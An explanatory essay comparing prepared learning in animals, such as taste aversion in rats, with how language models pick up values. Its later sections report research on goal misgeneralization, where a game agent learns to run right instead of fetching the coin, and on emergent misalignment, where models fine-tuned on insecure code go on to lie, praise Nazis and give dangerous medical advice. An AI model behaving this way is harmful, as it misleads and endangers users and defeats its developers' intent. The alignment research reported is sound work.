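# Prepared learning in animals as a model for shaping which values an AI acquires easily

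## What prepared learning is, and what it is compared with in AI

Prepared learning is an animal's readiness to learn certain associations much faster than others because of its species' evolutionary history. A rat that falls ill after a meal learns to avoid the taste of what it ate, but hardly ever learns to avoid a light that shone while it was eating. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, and it may be useful in artificial intelligence. Developers would like an AI model to acquire some values, such as honesty, after little training, and others only with difficulty or never. Whether animals offer any guide to this depends on what an animal brings to its learning and what could play the same part in a machine.

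### Conditioning and the assumption behind it

The psychologist Martin Seligman had an everyday example from his own table. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls eating filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, then one of his favourite foods, one evening in 1966. About six hours later he began to vomit, and from then on the sauce tasted foul to him. This looks like conditioning, the learning of a link between two events. The taste of the sauce was the *cue*, the signal an animal can learn from. The illness was the *outcome*, the event that the cue comes to predict. (The psychological literature has "conditioned stimulus" and "unconditioned stimulus" for the same two things.)

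Lumen Learning's *Classical Conditioning* describes how Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who first described classical conditioning, got dogs to salivate at the sound of a bell, at a light and at a touch on the leg. He followed these signals with meat powder, which makes dogs salivate without any training. If the bell then keeps sounding without food, the dogs salivate less and less, which is called *extinction*. In operant conditioning, which the American psychologist B. F. Skinner did most to develop, the trainer gives the animal food as reinforcement after a desired action, and the animal does that action more often.

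Pavlov thought the choice of signal and reflex hardly mattered. He held, in a lecture that Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, that signals can become linked with any of the inborn reflexes, so an experimenter may pick whichever is convenient. Skinner wrote that pigeons, rats, dogs, monkeys and humans "show amazingly similar properties of the learning process", in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Cumulative Record*. The underlying assumption, called equipotentiality, is that any cue will link to any outcome about as easily as any other. It was attractive because, if it held, psychologists could find the laws of learning by watching rats press levers and pigeons peck keys, and apply those laws everywhere. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, calls this programme general-process learning theory.

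### The animals that misbehaved

The first serious challenge came from Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who ran a business training animals for shop displays, fairs, zoos and television commercials. They had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described some of the failures.

One was a raccoon that was supposed to drop coins into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a coin, but it had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the box, pull it out again and clutch it for several seconds before releasing it and getting its food. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behavior earned no food and got worse with time, so the Brelands gave up the display.

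Trained behavior took longer to break down in the Brelands' pigs. A pig had to carry four or five large wooden coins to a bank for each reward, and at first it did so eagerly and fast. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and root at it again. The Brelands suspected a poor appetite and made the pigs hungrier, but this strengthened the habit. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day.

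The Brelands explained each intruding behaviour as part of the way the species gets its food in nature. Pigs root for food, and a raccoon's rubbing may serve to strip the shell from a crayfish. The Brelands called the pattern "instinctive drift". When an animal has a strong instinct close to the trained response, the response drifts towards the instinct, even when this takes more effort and delays the reward. They also listed three tacit assumptions that had misled them: that the animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that all responses can be conditioned about equally well to all stimuli.

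The report covers an impressive number of animals, and their failures were plain to see. But it is observational, as Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* points out, and nobody controlled the training conditions. Not every animal drifted, either. In one exhibit about a fifth of the chickens dragged toy capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, while most kept pecking the capsules out to the customer as trained. The cases also concern competition between actions, so they don't show whether animals link some cues to some outcomes more easily than others. To test that, an experimenter has to pair each cue with each outcome, and in Domjan's judgement nobody had done so convincingly until John Garcia and Robert Koelling published their rat experiment in 1966. Learning theorists did not welcome it, and Seligman remembers one of them dismissing Garcia's findings as very unlikely.

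### Seligman's scale

Seligman's own aversion to béarnaise fitted the standard account badly. Six hours passed between the taste and the illness, far longer than the delays in laboratory conditioning. The sauce became repellent to him, but the steak and the white plates did not. The aversion persisted after he learned that a stomach flu was going around and knew the sauce was not to blame, and it was still there thirteen years later. A special link between taste and illness also made evolutionary sense, since what an animal swallows is a likely cause of its sickness. One anecdote proves little, but together with Garcia's results it led Seligman to a general proposal.

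Seligman's 1970 paper *On the Generality of the Laws of Learning* replaced equipotentiality with a continuum. An association's place on it depends on how much input, such as the number of trials or pairings, an animal needs before it reliably produces the response that counts as evidence of learning. The association is *prepared* if very little input is enough, *unprepared* if it takes an ordinary course of repeated pairings, and *contraprepared* if it takes a great deal of input or if no amount is enough.

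The abstract of the paper's Spanish version, *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*, gives examples from several kinds of learning. Rats are prepared to link tastes with illness and contraprepared to link tastes with electric shock. Pigeons start pecking a lit key even when pecking doesn't affect the arrival of grain. Cats have trouble learning to lick themselves to escape from a box, and dogs do not learn to yawn for food. Pigeons are prepared to learn some responses and contraprepared to learn others. According to Simply Psychology, a pigeon learns within minutes to fly from one perch to another to avoid a shock, but training it to peck a disc for the same purpose rarely works. Pecking is part of how a pigeon feeds, not how it defends itself.

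Readiness to learn depends on the pairing of cue and outcome. *Associability*, the speed at which an animal links a given cue to a given outcome, is high for taste with illness and low for taste with shock, so taste is not a strong or weak cue in general. A brighter light or a stronger shock speeds up learning whatever the experimenter pairs it with, so someone who only counted trials would mistake the effect of intensity for preparedness.

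A harder objection is that the scale can become circular. Someone who calls an association prepared because animals learn it fast, and then explains the fast learning by its preparedness, has explained nothing. According to Simply Psychology, the solution is to define an association's relevance to survival independently of how easily the animal learns it. Ohman and Mineka (2001), who defend an evolutionary account of fear, similarly argue in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* that calling something an adaptation is useful only if it leads to ideas that researchers can test.

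Seligman also speculated that the laws of learning might vary along the scale, with different mechanisms operating in different parts of it. In 1971 he extended the idea of prepared learning to human phobias. By 1980 his 1970 paper had been cited more than 300 times, but he considered it a failure because the researchers who cited it kept looking for similarities between species instead of differences.

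### Instinct, prepared association, general learning

A prepared association requires some experience of the pairing, whereas an instinct requires none. Some danger signals frighten a mammal the first time it meets them, so the input required is zero on Seligman's measure. Seligman, by contrast, would presumably have gone on ordering béarnaise had he not been sick that night. He inherited a readiness to blame a taste for sickness, but which taste he blamed depended on what he ate that evening. General learning covers the pairings for which a species has no special readiness. On Ohman and Mineka's account, an arbitrary cue can still come to signal danger, but the link will be harder to learn or will extinguish sooner.

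Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, offer a model of how an animal can inherit a readiness to learn an association without inheriting the association itself. In the model, genes mostly set the parameters of learning, and experience builds the network of associations. Each time the animal meets an item, that item's weight in memory rises. The weight decays between meetings unless it has reached a threshold, after which the memory is permanent. With a rise of 1 unit per meeting, a decay of 0.1 units a minute and a threshold of 4, an item that turns up every five minutes gains 1 and loses 0.5 each time, so it becomes permanent after 30 to 40 minutes. An item that turns up once an hour never becomes permanent, because each gain vanishes before the next meeting. If a mutation raises the gain for one class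 of items from 1 to 4, a single meeting is enough, although the genes contain no record of any particular item. Attention also matters in the model, because an animal learns only from what its senses and attention let through.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers usually train it in stages.

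In *pretraining*, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. The network predicts what comes next at each point, and an algorithm slightly adjusts all the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, and can write as a virtuous person or a dishonest one depending on the context. *Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with the sort of reply the developers want, so that the model answers as an assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a scoring process grades them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

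For a mathematics problem, the score may come from a program that checks the result. For conduct, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a separate model to predict those preferences and use its predictions as the score. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In constitutional AI, a model does much of the judging, guided by a written list of principles. Alignment is the effort to make an AI's conduct match what people intend. *Bioalignment* (2026) describes RLHF and constitutional AI as the dominant approaches to it and observes that both operate mainly on behaviour.

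*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes reinforcement learning as behaviourist in its formal structure, which links it to Skinner. The trainer rewards outputs and specifies nothing about what goes on inside the model. The model may therefore learn something other than what the trainer meant to reward, because after pretraining it is no longer a blank slate, just as the Brelands' raccoon was not one when its training began.

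Every learner needs a *prior*, or learning bias, which is whatever makes some conclusions easier to reach than others from the same data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, by doubling, or with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. Both rules fit the data, so a preference for doubling has to come from the learner. In a neural network, the prior comes from the arrangement of the connections, the starting weights, the algorithm that adjusts them and any earlier training. For instance, an image network that applies the same small filters at every position needs far fewer pictures to recognise a cat in an unfamiliar corner of the frame than a network that has to learn each position separately.

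In probability theory, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis. Suppose a learner starts at 99 to 1 against a rule, and each example favours the rule by 3 to 1. After four examples the odds are 81 to 99, still against the rule. The fifth example makes them 243 to 99 in favour. A learner that started at even odds would have favoured the rule after one example. Neural networks do not literally do this calculation, but it shows how a prior affects the quantity Seligman used, the amount of input needed before the response appears.

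### What counts as a value in a model

Here, a model's *value* means a disposition to favour certain outcomes or conduct across varied situations, including ones absent from its training. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on customer-service conversations in which the assistant admits when it does not know something. If the model then admits ignorance to customers, it has learned the task. If it also reports a failed test when working as a programming agent, even though a false report of success would have gone unnoticed, that is some evidence that it values honesty. One such case would not be enough, and the test situations have to differ from the training examples in more than wording.

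*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that current AI systems have "acquired preferences" and no "inherent values", because they lack the bodily machinery, shaped by survival and reproduction, that makes biological values persistent and flexible. This may well be right as a claim about origins, and it does not contradict the definition of values above, which requires neither a body nor feelings. But experimenters can measure whether a model's disposition holds up under pressure or further training, whatever its origin.

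### The comparison, and two separate aims

In an animal, evolution supplies the bias and a lifetime of experience supplies the data. In a model, the designer supplies the bias by choosing the network's form and the training method, and the training examples supply the data. Pretraining is learning from data, but it also acts as a source of bias for every later stage, because fine-tuning starts from the weights it produced. Researchers disagree about how closely evolution corresponds to any stage of training.

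A designer who borrows from animals may want a model to acquire a value easily, from few examples, or to keep the value once acquired. One can happen without the other. The Brelands' pigs learned the coin routine very quickly but lost it within months, even though they still got food for every completed round. In Lotem and Halpern's model, separate parameters set how fast a memory builds and how fast it fades. If a learner updates odds, however, easy acquisition and retention go together. A learner that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a rule accepts it at once, and needs contrary evidence as strong as those odds to give it up.

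*Bioalignment* proposes a durable "innate preference" in a model's weights as a fallback in case someone circumvents the explicit safety training or that training degrades. RLHF also changes the weights, so being in the weights does not set such a preference apart. Only a test could show whether it outlasts the other training. Durability also carries a risk that ease of learning does not. If developers instil the wrong value, or a poor approximation of the right one, whatever protects it from tampering will also make it harder for them to correct.

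## Taste aversion: how an animal settles on one cause

An animal that falls ill has seen, heard, smelled and tasted many things in the hours before, most of them unrelated to the illness. A rat nearly always settles on a taste as the cause. John Garcia discovered this while studying the effects of low-dose radiation at a US Navy laboratory. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. Domjan traces the discovery to the bottles, which were plastic in the chamber and glass at home, so the water may have tasted slightly different. To test this, Garcia and his colleagues put saccharin in the chamber water, and the rats drank much less of it.

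This could mean that rats notice tastes more than other cues, or that they learn unusually well from illness, whatever comes before it. Or they might learn to link taste with illness more easily than they learn other pairings.

### The bright, noisy water

To separate these possibilities, Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. Some rats got a foot shock when they drank, and others became ill from X-rays or a toxin. After repeated trials, Garcia and Koelling tested the cues separately, offering sweet water without the light and noise, and unsweetened water with them. The shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, and the rats that had been made ill did the reverse.

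The speed of learning has to depend on which cue is paired with which outcome, because the sick rats learned more about the taste and the shocked rats learned more about the light and noise. Psychologists call this crossed pattern a *double dissociation*. If taste were simply more noticeable, both groups should have learned more about it. If illness were simply the stronger outcome, the sick rats should have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Even the two assumptions together don't explain the result, because the more noticeable cue would still come first in both groups. Domjan adds that people tend to remember the experiment as a discovery about poison, although it is just as much evidence of a special link between shock and what a rat sees and hears.

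Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and got the same crossed result. *Science* had rejected the first experiment but published this one. The second was weaker because a rat can see a pellet's size before biting it but can't taste it until it bites.

### The missing control groups

All the rats in the 1966 experiment received the cues together with an outcome, so no group showed how much a rat would drink without conditioning, or how it would treat sweet water after an illness unconnected with drinking. The learning theorist M. E. Bitterman criticized this omission in *Science* in 1975. Gradowski's *From fringe to mainstream* recounts that he also had a rival explanation for the pellet experiment. He argued that a taste, unlike a sight, can linger until the illness begins, and that the rats saw the pellet shortly before the shock, which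 is good timing for conditioning, but tasted it only as the shock arrived or afterwards. The timing objection is fair for the pellets, but it doesn't apply to the bright, noisy water, where every cue came with the lick.

Garcia answered his critics in an award speech, *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, in which he said he was "sick of pseudoconditioning" (a change in behaviour that comes from the outcome alone, without any pairing). He pointed out that some rats in his first saccharin experiment, in 1955, drank plain water before the radiation and did not later avoid saccharin. This is a good answer for taste and illness, but it doesn't cover the other three pairings in the full experiment. Gradowski argues that nobody needed such a control, because rats normally like sweet water. But a healthy rat's liking for saccharin is weak evidence of how a recently sick rat will treat an unfamiliar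 taste, and Domjan had found that sick rats avoid new flavours more than healthy ones do until they recover.

Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland made this worry testable in 1976 by suggesting that each outcome might make a rat more sensitive to one kind of cue. Shock would make it more sensitive to sights and sounds, and illness to tastes. The crossed result could then appear without the rat linking any cue to an outcome. Van Miller and Domjan found evidence of such *sensitization*. Rats that had just received a shock avoided a new light or noise, and rats injected with lithium, which causes nausea, avoided saccharin 35 minutes later. Shock had no such effect on taste, and lithium had none on light or noise. But the effects were brief. A shock given five minutes before the test had no effect, and neither did an injection given six hours before it.

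Sensitization could still have distorted an experiment with many trials, since the illness from one trial might change what the rat attended to on the next. Miller and Domjan therefore used a single trial and gave every conditioned rat both outcomes. On the first day, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. It then received lithium, a shock, or a harmless injection of salt water. The next day, the rats that had received lithium got a shock, and the shocked rats got lithium. The rats then spent three days in the apparatus without cue or outcome, to remove any fear of the place, before the test on the sixth day.

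By then all the conditioned rats had been both sick and shocked, and differed only in which outcome had followed the cue. Rats that had tasted saccharin before the illness almost completely stopped drinking it, and rats that had seen the light before the shock almost completely stopped drinking from a spout that produced the light. The other two pairings, saccharin with shock and light with illness, produced no sign of learning. Neither sensitization nor a general wariness after a bad experience can explain this.

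Unlike illness, shock is also sudden and felt on the skin, so perhaps an outcome links most easily to cues with similar timing. According to Garcia, however, the selectivity did not change when several researchers varied the place and pattern of the shock to imitate the effect of illness on licking. The selectivity also does not depend on measuring how much a rat drinks. In Miller's 1984 experiments, rats froze at a noise that had preceded shock, and gaped and wiped their chins at a taste that had preceded illness.

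The case for selective association in rats is strong, but it rests on few experiments. Domjan estimates that of about three thousand published reports on taste aversion, fewer than a dozen include all four pairings, and most of those came from his laboratory or Garcia's. Overmier and Meyers-Manor (2015), in *Alerts for Assessing "Biological Constraints" on Learning*, warn that poor design may have produced some of the other claims of this kind, but they accept Garcia's conclusion because of the later controls.

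### Rats one day old

An adult rat has eaten thousands of times, and each time a taste has come before some feeling in the gut. It may have learned that tastes go with internal events, and that sights and sounds go with things that happen to its skin. If so, the bias would come from general learning, and Seligman's scale would reflect the rat's experience rather than what it inherited.

It would be difficult to raise rats in a world where tastes predict skin pain as often as nausea, so Domjan and his colleagues tested very young ones. Because five-day-old pups cannot yet see or hear, the experimenters used a smooth cardboard floor as the external cue, and ran saccharin into the pups' mouths for the taste. Later they measured how much saccharin each pup swallowed, and how long it stayed on cardboard when it could move to towelling. Illness produced an aversion only to the saccharin, and shock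 only to the cardboard. Pups one day old gave similar results.

One-day-old pups have had little time to learn which kinds of event go together, so it is hard to believe that the whole bias comes from experience after birth. Experience in the womb could still be a source, though Domjan finds a strong genetic basis more plausible. Touch was the only external cue the pups could use, so the results don't cover light and sound.

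Unlike adult rats, the one-day-old pups learned to avoid saccharin only if the injection followed immediately. When it came 30 or 90 minutes later, they did not learn the aversion. Selective association can therefore exist without the ability to learn over long delays, and the two need separate explanations.

### Illness that comes hours later

In most conditioning experiments with sights and sounds, learning fails if the outcome follows by more than a few seconds. Garcia and his colleagues found that a 30-minute delay between sweet water and an injection hardly weakened the aversion. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning*, rats still learned with delays as long as 75 minutes, and adult rats in other experiments have learned with delays of several hours.

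Seligman and others took the rat's ability to learn over long delays as evidence against general laws of learning. Overmier and Meyers-Manor find this evidence weaker. The delay that produces the best learning has always varied with the response, from about half a second for a blink to 30 seconds or more for salivation in Pavlov's dogs. It also grows with the time between trials, which is a day or longer in taste experiments. In their view, the rat's long delays are an extreme case of this ordinary variation. This argument does not weaken the crossed result in the same way, so the crossed result is better evidence for preparedness.

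The long delays still need an explanation. One proposal was that the taste stays in the mouth or comes back up from the stomach, so the real delay is short. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, cite evidence that aftertaste is not necessary, which also weakens Bitterman's point about lingering tastes. The psychologist Sam Revusky proposed that selectivity explains the long delays. If illness links readily only to tastes, the sights and sounds of the intervening hours cannot compete, and the last taste is still the best candidate. But rats learn less as the delay grows even if they taste nothing in the meantime, and Domjan's pups showed selectivity without learning over long delays.

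Kalat and Rozin suggested that the delay weakens learning because the rat gradually learns that the food is safe. They tested this against the idea that the memory of the taste fades. Some rats drank an unfamiliar solution half an hour before poisoning. Others drank it four hours before and again half an hour before. If memory fades, the second drink should refresh it, so these rats should acquire at least as strong an aversion as the first group. They acquired a weaker one in all four versions of the experiment. In another test, rats that had drunk a solution once, three weeks before the day of poisoning, learned less aversion to it than rats that had never tasted it. The earlier drink still affected them after three weeks, so rats are unlikely to forget a taste within six hours.

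When rats link an illness to a cause, they favour taste over other cues, and new tastes over familiar ones. A rat that drinks something new and something familiar before it falls ill mostly learns to avoid the new drink, even if it had the familiar one more recently. Rats can learn to avoid familiar foods too, but less readily.

The brain has to connect a flavour with an illness that comes later, and recent work partly explains how. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and made them ill with a lithium injection 30 minutes later. Mice that had never tasted the drink before developed a strong aversion to it, but mice that had drunk it on the four previous days did not. The researchers mapped activity across the whole brain and found one network, in the amygdala, that responded more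 to the new flavour than to the familiar one during drinking, during the illness and when the mice were given the flavour again days later.

They then recorded single neurons in the central amygdala. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of them, against 11 per cent for water. Almost all of these flavour neurons became less active once the mouse stopped drinking. When the illness came, cells in the hindbrain that signal sickness made them fire again. The neurons that this signal activated most responded more strongly to the flavour when the mouse next tasted it. Switching on the hindbrain cells half an hour after a drink created an aversion without lithium, though again only to a new flavour. In mice without those cells, illness no longer reactivated the flavour neurons more than other neurons, and the mice learned the aversion less well.

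The sickness signal therefore goes to a part of the brain where recent new flavours have left a trace, so the animal does not have to consider everything it did that day. Zimmerman and colleagues describe this as a built-in prior. However, they compared a new flavour with water, so how well the mechanism separates two new flavours is an open question.

Something also has to mark the flavour neurons during the quiet half hour. Zimmerman and colleagues proposed a chemical signal inside the cells, because the activity of one enzyme there rose after a new flavour and hardly at all after a familiar one. *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) adds a role for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that reaches the central amygdala both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. Mice learned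 the aversion less well when the researchers reduced this supply. The term "eligibility trace" comes from reinforcement learning, where some algorithms keep a fading record of recent actions so that a late reward can still strengthen the right ones. Such a trace ordinarily records whatever happened recently, but the mouse's appears to favour new flavours from the start.

### Quail and vampire bats

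If the bias is an adaptation to how rats feed, animals that feed differently should have different biases. Bobwhite quail, like rats, learn in one trial to avoid flavoured water if a drug makes them ill half an hour later. But unlike rats, they also learn to avoid water darkened with vegetable dye, and colour affects them more than taste. This makes sense for a bird that finds its food by eye. Not all birds share this bias, though. Garcia describes Australian experiments in which poisoned pigeons readily learned to avoid salty water but were poor at learning to avoid blue water.

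Vampire bats eat only blood, so they are unlikely ever to eat a poisonous meal. *An exception to the rule* (Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef, 2003) compared them with one insect-eating and two fruit-eating species. According to Milius, in *Vampire bats don't learn from bad lunch*, the other bats ate food flavoured with cinnamon, and the vampires drank cow's blood with citric acid, which earlier tests had shown they could detect. An injection then made the animals vomit, either right after the meal or an hour later. Whatever the delay, the fruit and insect eaters barely touched the flavoured food the next time. The vampires had been just as sick but showed no significant aversion.

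Three other kinds of bat learned normally, so the failure is not shared by all bats. It fits the idea that vampire bats lost a specialised ability they no longer needed, but Ratcliffe and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with taste aversion being an adaptation. The comparison included only one specialist species, which received a different flavour from the others, and vampire bats differ from fruit bats in many ways besides diet. To observe selection producing a learning bias, researchers have to breed animals for it, as some have done with flies.

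### A learning rate for each pair

A simple equation can reproduce much of this behaviour. Rescorla and the psychologist Allan Wagner published it in 1972 to explain why animals learn most from outcomes that surprise them. Let V be the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome, starting at 0, and let 1 stand for complete prediction. On each trial that ends in the outcome, every cue present changes by

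change in V = a(cue, outcome) × (1 − sum of V)

The sum runs over all the cues present, so the bracket measures how surprising the outcome still is. The learning rate, *a*, represents associability. In Rescorla and Wagner's version, it is the product of one number for the cue and another for the outcome. That version cannot produce Garcia and Koelling's result, because if taste has a larger number than light, the animal will learn about taste faster whatever the outcome is. To get the reversal, *a* has to take a separate value for each pair of cue and outcome.

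Suppose the rate is 0.5 for taste and 0.05 for light when the outcome is illness. On the first trial nothing predicts the illness, so the bracket equals 1 and the links rise to 0.50 for taste and 0.05 for light. On the second trial the bracket is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so taste gains 0.225 and light gains 0.0225.

| Trials ending in illness | Taste, with light present | Light, with taste present | Light trained alone |
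|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.0725 | 0.0975 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Limit | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 |

The two cues share the available prediction in proportion to their learning rates, ten to one, and then learning stops. The light ends up at only 0.09 largely because the taste already predicts most of the outcome, an effect psychologists call *overshadowing*. Trained alone, the light would eventually approach 1, but it would need 14 trials to pass one half and 45 to pass 0.9, whereas taste reaches one half in a single trial.

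A low rate therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Galef and Dalrymple, in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, found that illness makes rats develop an aversion to the look of a food, and a stronger one than to the look of the bin that held it or the chamber they ate in. Rats can also learn to avoid a flavour that signals shock. According to Garcia, they treat that flavour as a warning and do not come to dislike it, whereas a flavour that has preceded illness makes them gape and retch. A test after one bout of sickness can't show whether the vampire bats' rate for flavour and illness is zero or only very low.

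In machine learning, the same arithmetic is called the delta rule. It trains the simplest kind of neural network, in which each input connects directly to each output. Such a network normally has one learning rate for every connection. To imitate the rat, a designer would set a high rate on the connection from taste to illness and a low rate on the connection from taste to shock. A language model has no inputs labelled this way, and other factors determine which of several cues it learns.

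What the learner already knows matters as much as the learning rates. Leon Kamin trained rats to fear a tone that came before a shock, then presented the tone and a light together before the same shock. The rats learned little or nothing about the light. The tone had *blocked* it, because the shock was no longer a surprise. The equation predicts blocking even for a favoured cue such as taste. If the light has already reached 0.9 when the taste is added, the taste gains only 0.05 on that trial instead of 0.5, and can never exceed about 0.09. A designer who gave some value a high learning rate could lose the advantage by letting the model first learn another way to predict its rewards. It is less certain how far one can rely on blocking, since it never appeared in one series of fifteen experiments with standard procedures, perhaps because of the kind of cues involved.

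The equation also sometimes gets the direction of the effect wrong in taste aversion itself. The smell of almond is a weak cue for a poisoned rat, so the equation predicts that a strong taste presented with it will overshadow it. Garcia's group found the opposite. Rats that met the smell together with a taste before falling ill later avoided the smell strongly, even without the taste. A 30-minute delay before illness abolished learning about the smell alone, but a two-hour delay made no difference when a taste had accompanied it. Hawks poisoned after eating a black mouse later refused both black and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted odd, they fled from the next black mouse on sight but ate white ones eagerly. A strong cue can evidently increase what an animal learns about a weak cue from the same food. An equation in which cues only compete for a fixed total cannot represent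 this.

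## Which of several possible values a trained model picks up

Garcia and Koelling's rats drank water that had a taste and also set off a light and a noise, and the kind of outcome determined which of these they learned to avoid. Training data for language models are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose raters prefer honest replies, and the honest replies also tend to be longer and more polite. A model that favours honesty will score well, but so will one that favours length or politeness. Which disposition the model acquires therefore depends on its prior and on whether any of the examples separate these qualities.

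### Features that networks prefer

When two features predict the right answer equally well, neural networks often rely more on one than the other, and sometimes they rely more on the worse predictor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its *availability*, which covers whatever else makes a network likely to use it. Nonlinear networks were more biased towards available features than linear ones, and extra layers increased the bias. Availability is more like the brightness of a light than like Garcia's associability, since it belongs to the feature regardless of what the feature predicts.

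To find out which feature a network has learned, researchers need cases where the candidate features predict different answers. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the network wrongly relies more on the first, as shown by its answers when the two conflict.

An agent can learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers had in mind, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent tended to miss it and run to the end of the level. It had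 learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

The problem was easy to fix in CoinRun. The more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agent ignored it. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But a designer can only make this kind of fix after noticing that the training data don't distinguish between two goals. Examples that separate being honest from seeming honest to a rater are also much harder to collect.

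### Deep values and surface preferences

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for a similar confusion. Each model was shown an imaginary user's past choices and asked what the user would choose next. In every past choice, a moral value went together with a superficial trait. For instance, the user might always prefer a legal tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and behaves consistently. The test question swapped the superficial traits, so that the tool that avoids harm was consistent and the tool that corrects errors was adaptive. A model that generalized from the moral value would predict that the user would choose the tool that avoids harm, while one that generalized from the superficial trait would predict the adaptive tool.

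Nine models followed the value rather than the surface trait in only 30 per cent of about 105,000 trials, and each did so less than half the time. The rate was about 30 per cent whether a model saw a handful of past choices or forty. One would expect this if the models were updating the odds between the two explanations, because each example fitted both equally well and so left the odds unchanged. The result is therefore a fairly direct measurement of the models' prior, which favoured the surface trait by about seven to three.

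Telling the models to generalise from the deeper value raised the rate only to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25. The value itself mattered more, with models following tradition 51 per cent of the time, universalism 42 per cent, and fidelity and self-improvement least often. They were more likely to follow values they rated as distinctive and less likely to follow those they rated as popular. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that repeating a common value more often in the training data may do less than making it stand out.

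The models may not have been wrong, since a user who always picks adaptive software may simply like adaptive software. People tested by Ashkinaze and colleagues predicted the expected choice 91 per cent of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred. Nobody measured how often people would infer the value from the examples alone. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and they learned only from text in the prompt. Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, could give a different result.

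### Insecure code and broad misconduct

In the Deep Value Benchmark, the models picked the shallower explanation. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something much broader than its examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming requests that the assistant always answered with insecure code, which the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't warn about. The resulting models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Betley's group called this *emergent misalignment*.

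The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be harmful". Models trained on them learned the broad rule, even though the narrow one describes the data more exactly. Experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which reproduced the effect in three families of models, some with only half a billion weights. One version produced the effect by changing the model only through a *rank-1 adapter*, a very small addition to the frozen weights that detects a single pattern in the network's activity and adds a single pattern in response.

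Researchers are still investigating why the broad rule is easier to learn. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, mention Turner and colleagues' suggestion that the broad solution is more "stable", roughly meaning that small changes to the weights disturb it less. Another explanation involves pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features, to search GPT-4o for features that could push it towards misconduct. In the pretraining text, the most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

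In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behaviour almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. If this is right, the model has already learned a harmful character from its earlier training text, and fine-tuning on insecure code can easily strengthen it.

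*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for a rival account, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. This fits a finding by Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, that training a model to stop refusing requests in one domain can also cause misconduct in others. The two accounts are compatible. Vetter and colleagues saw features for deception and manipulation grow stronger while features for safety and the assistant's identity grew weaker.

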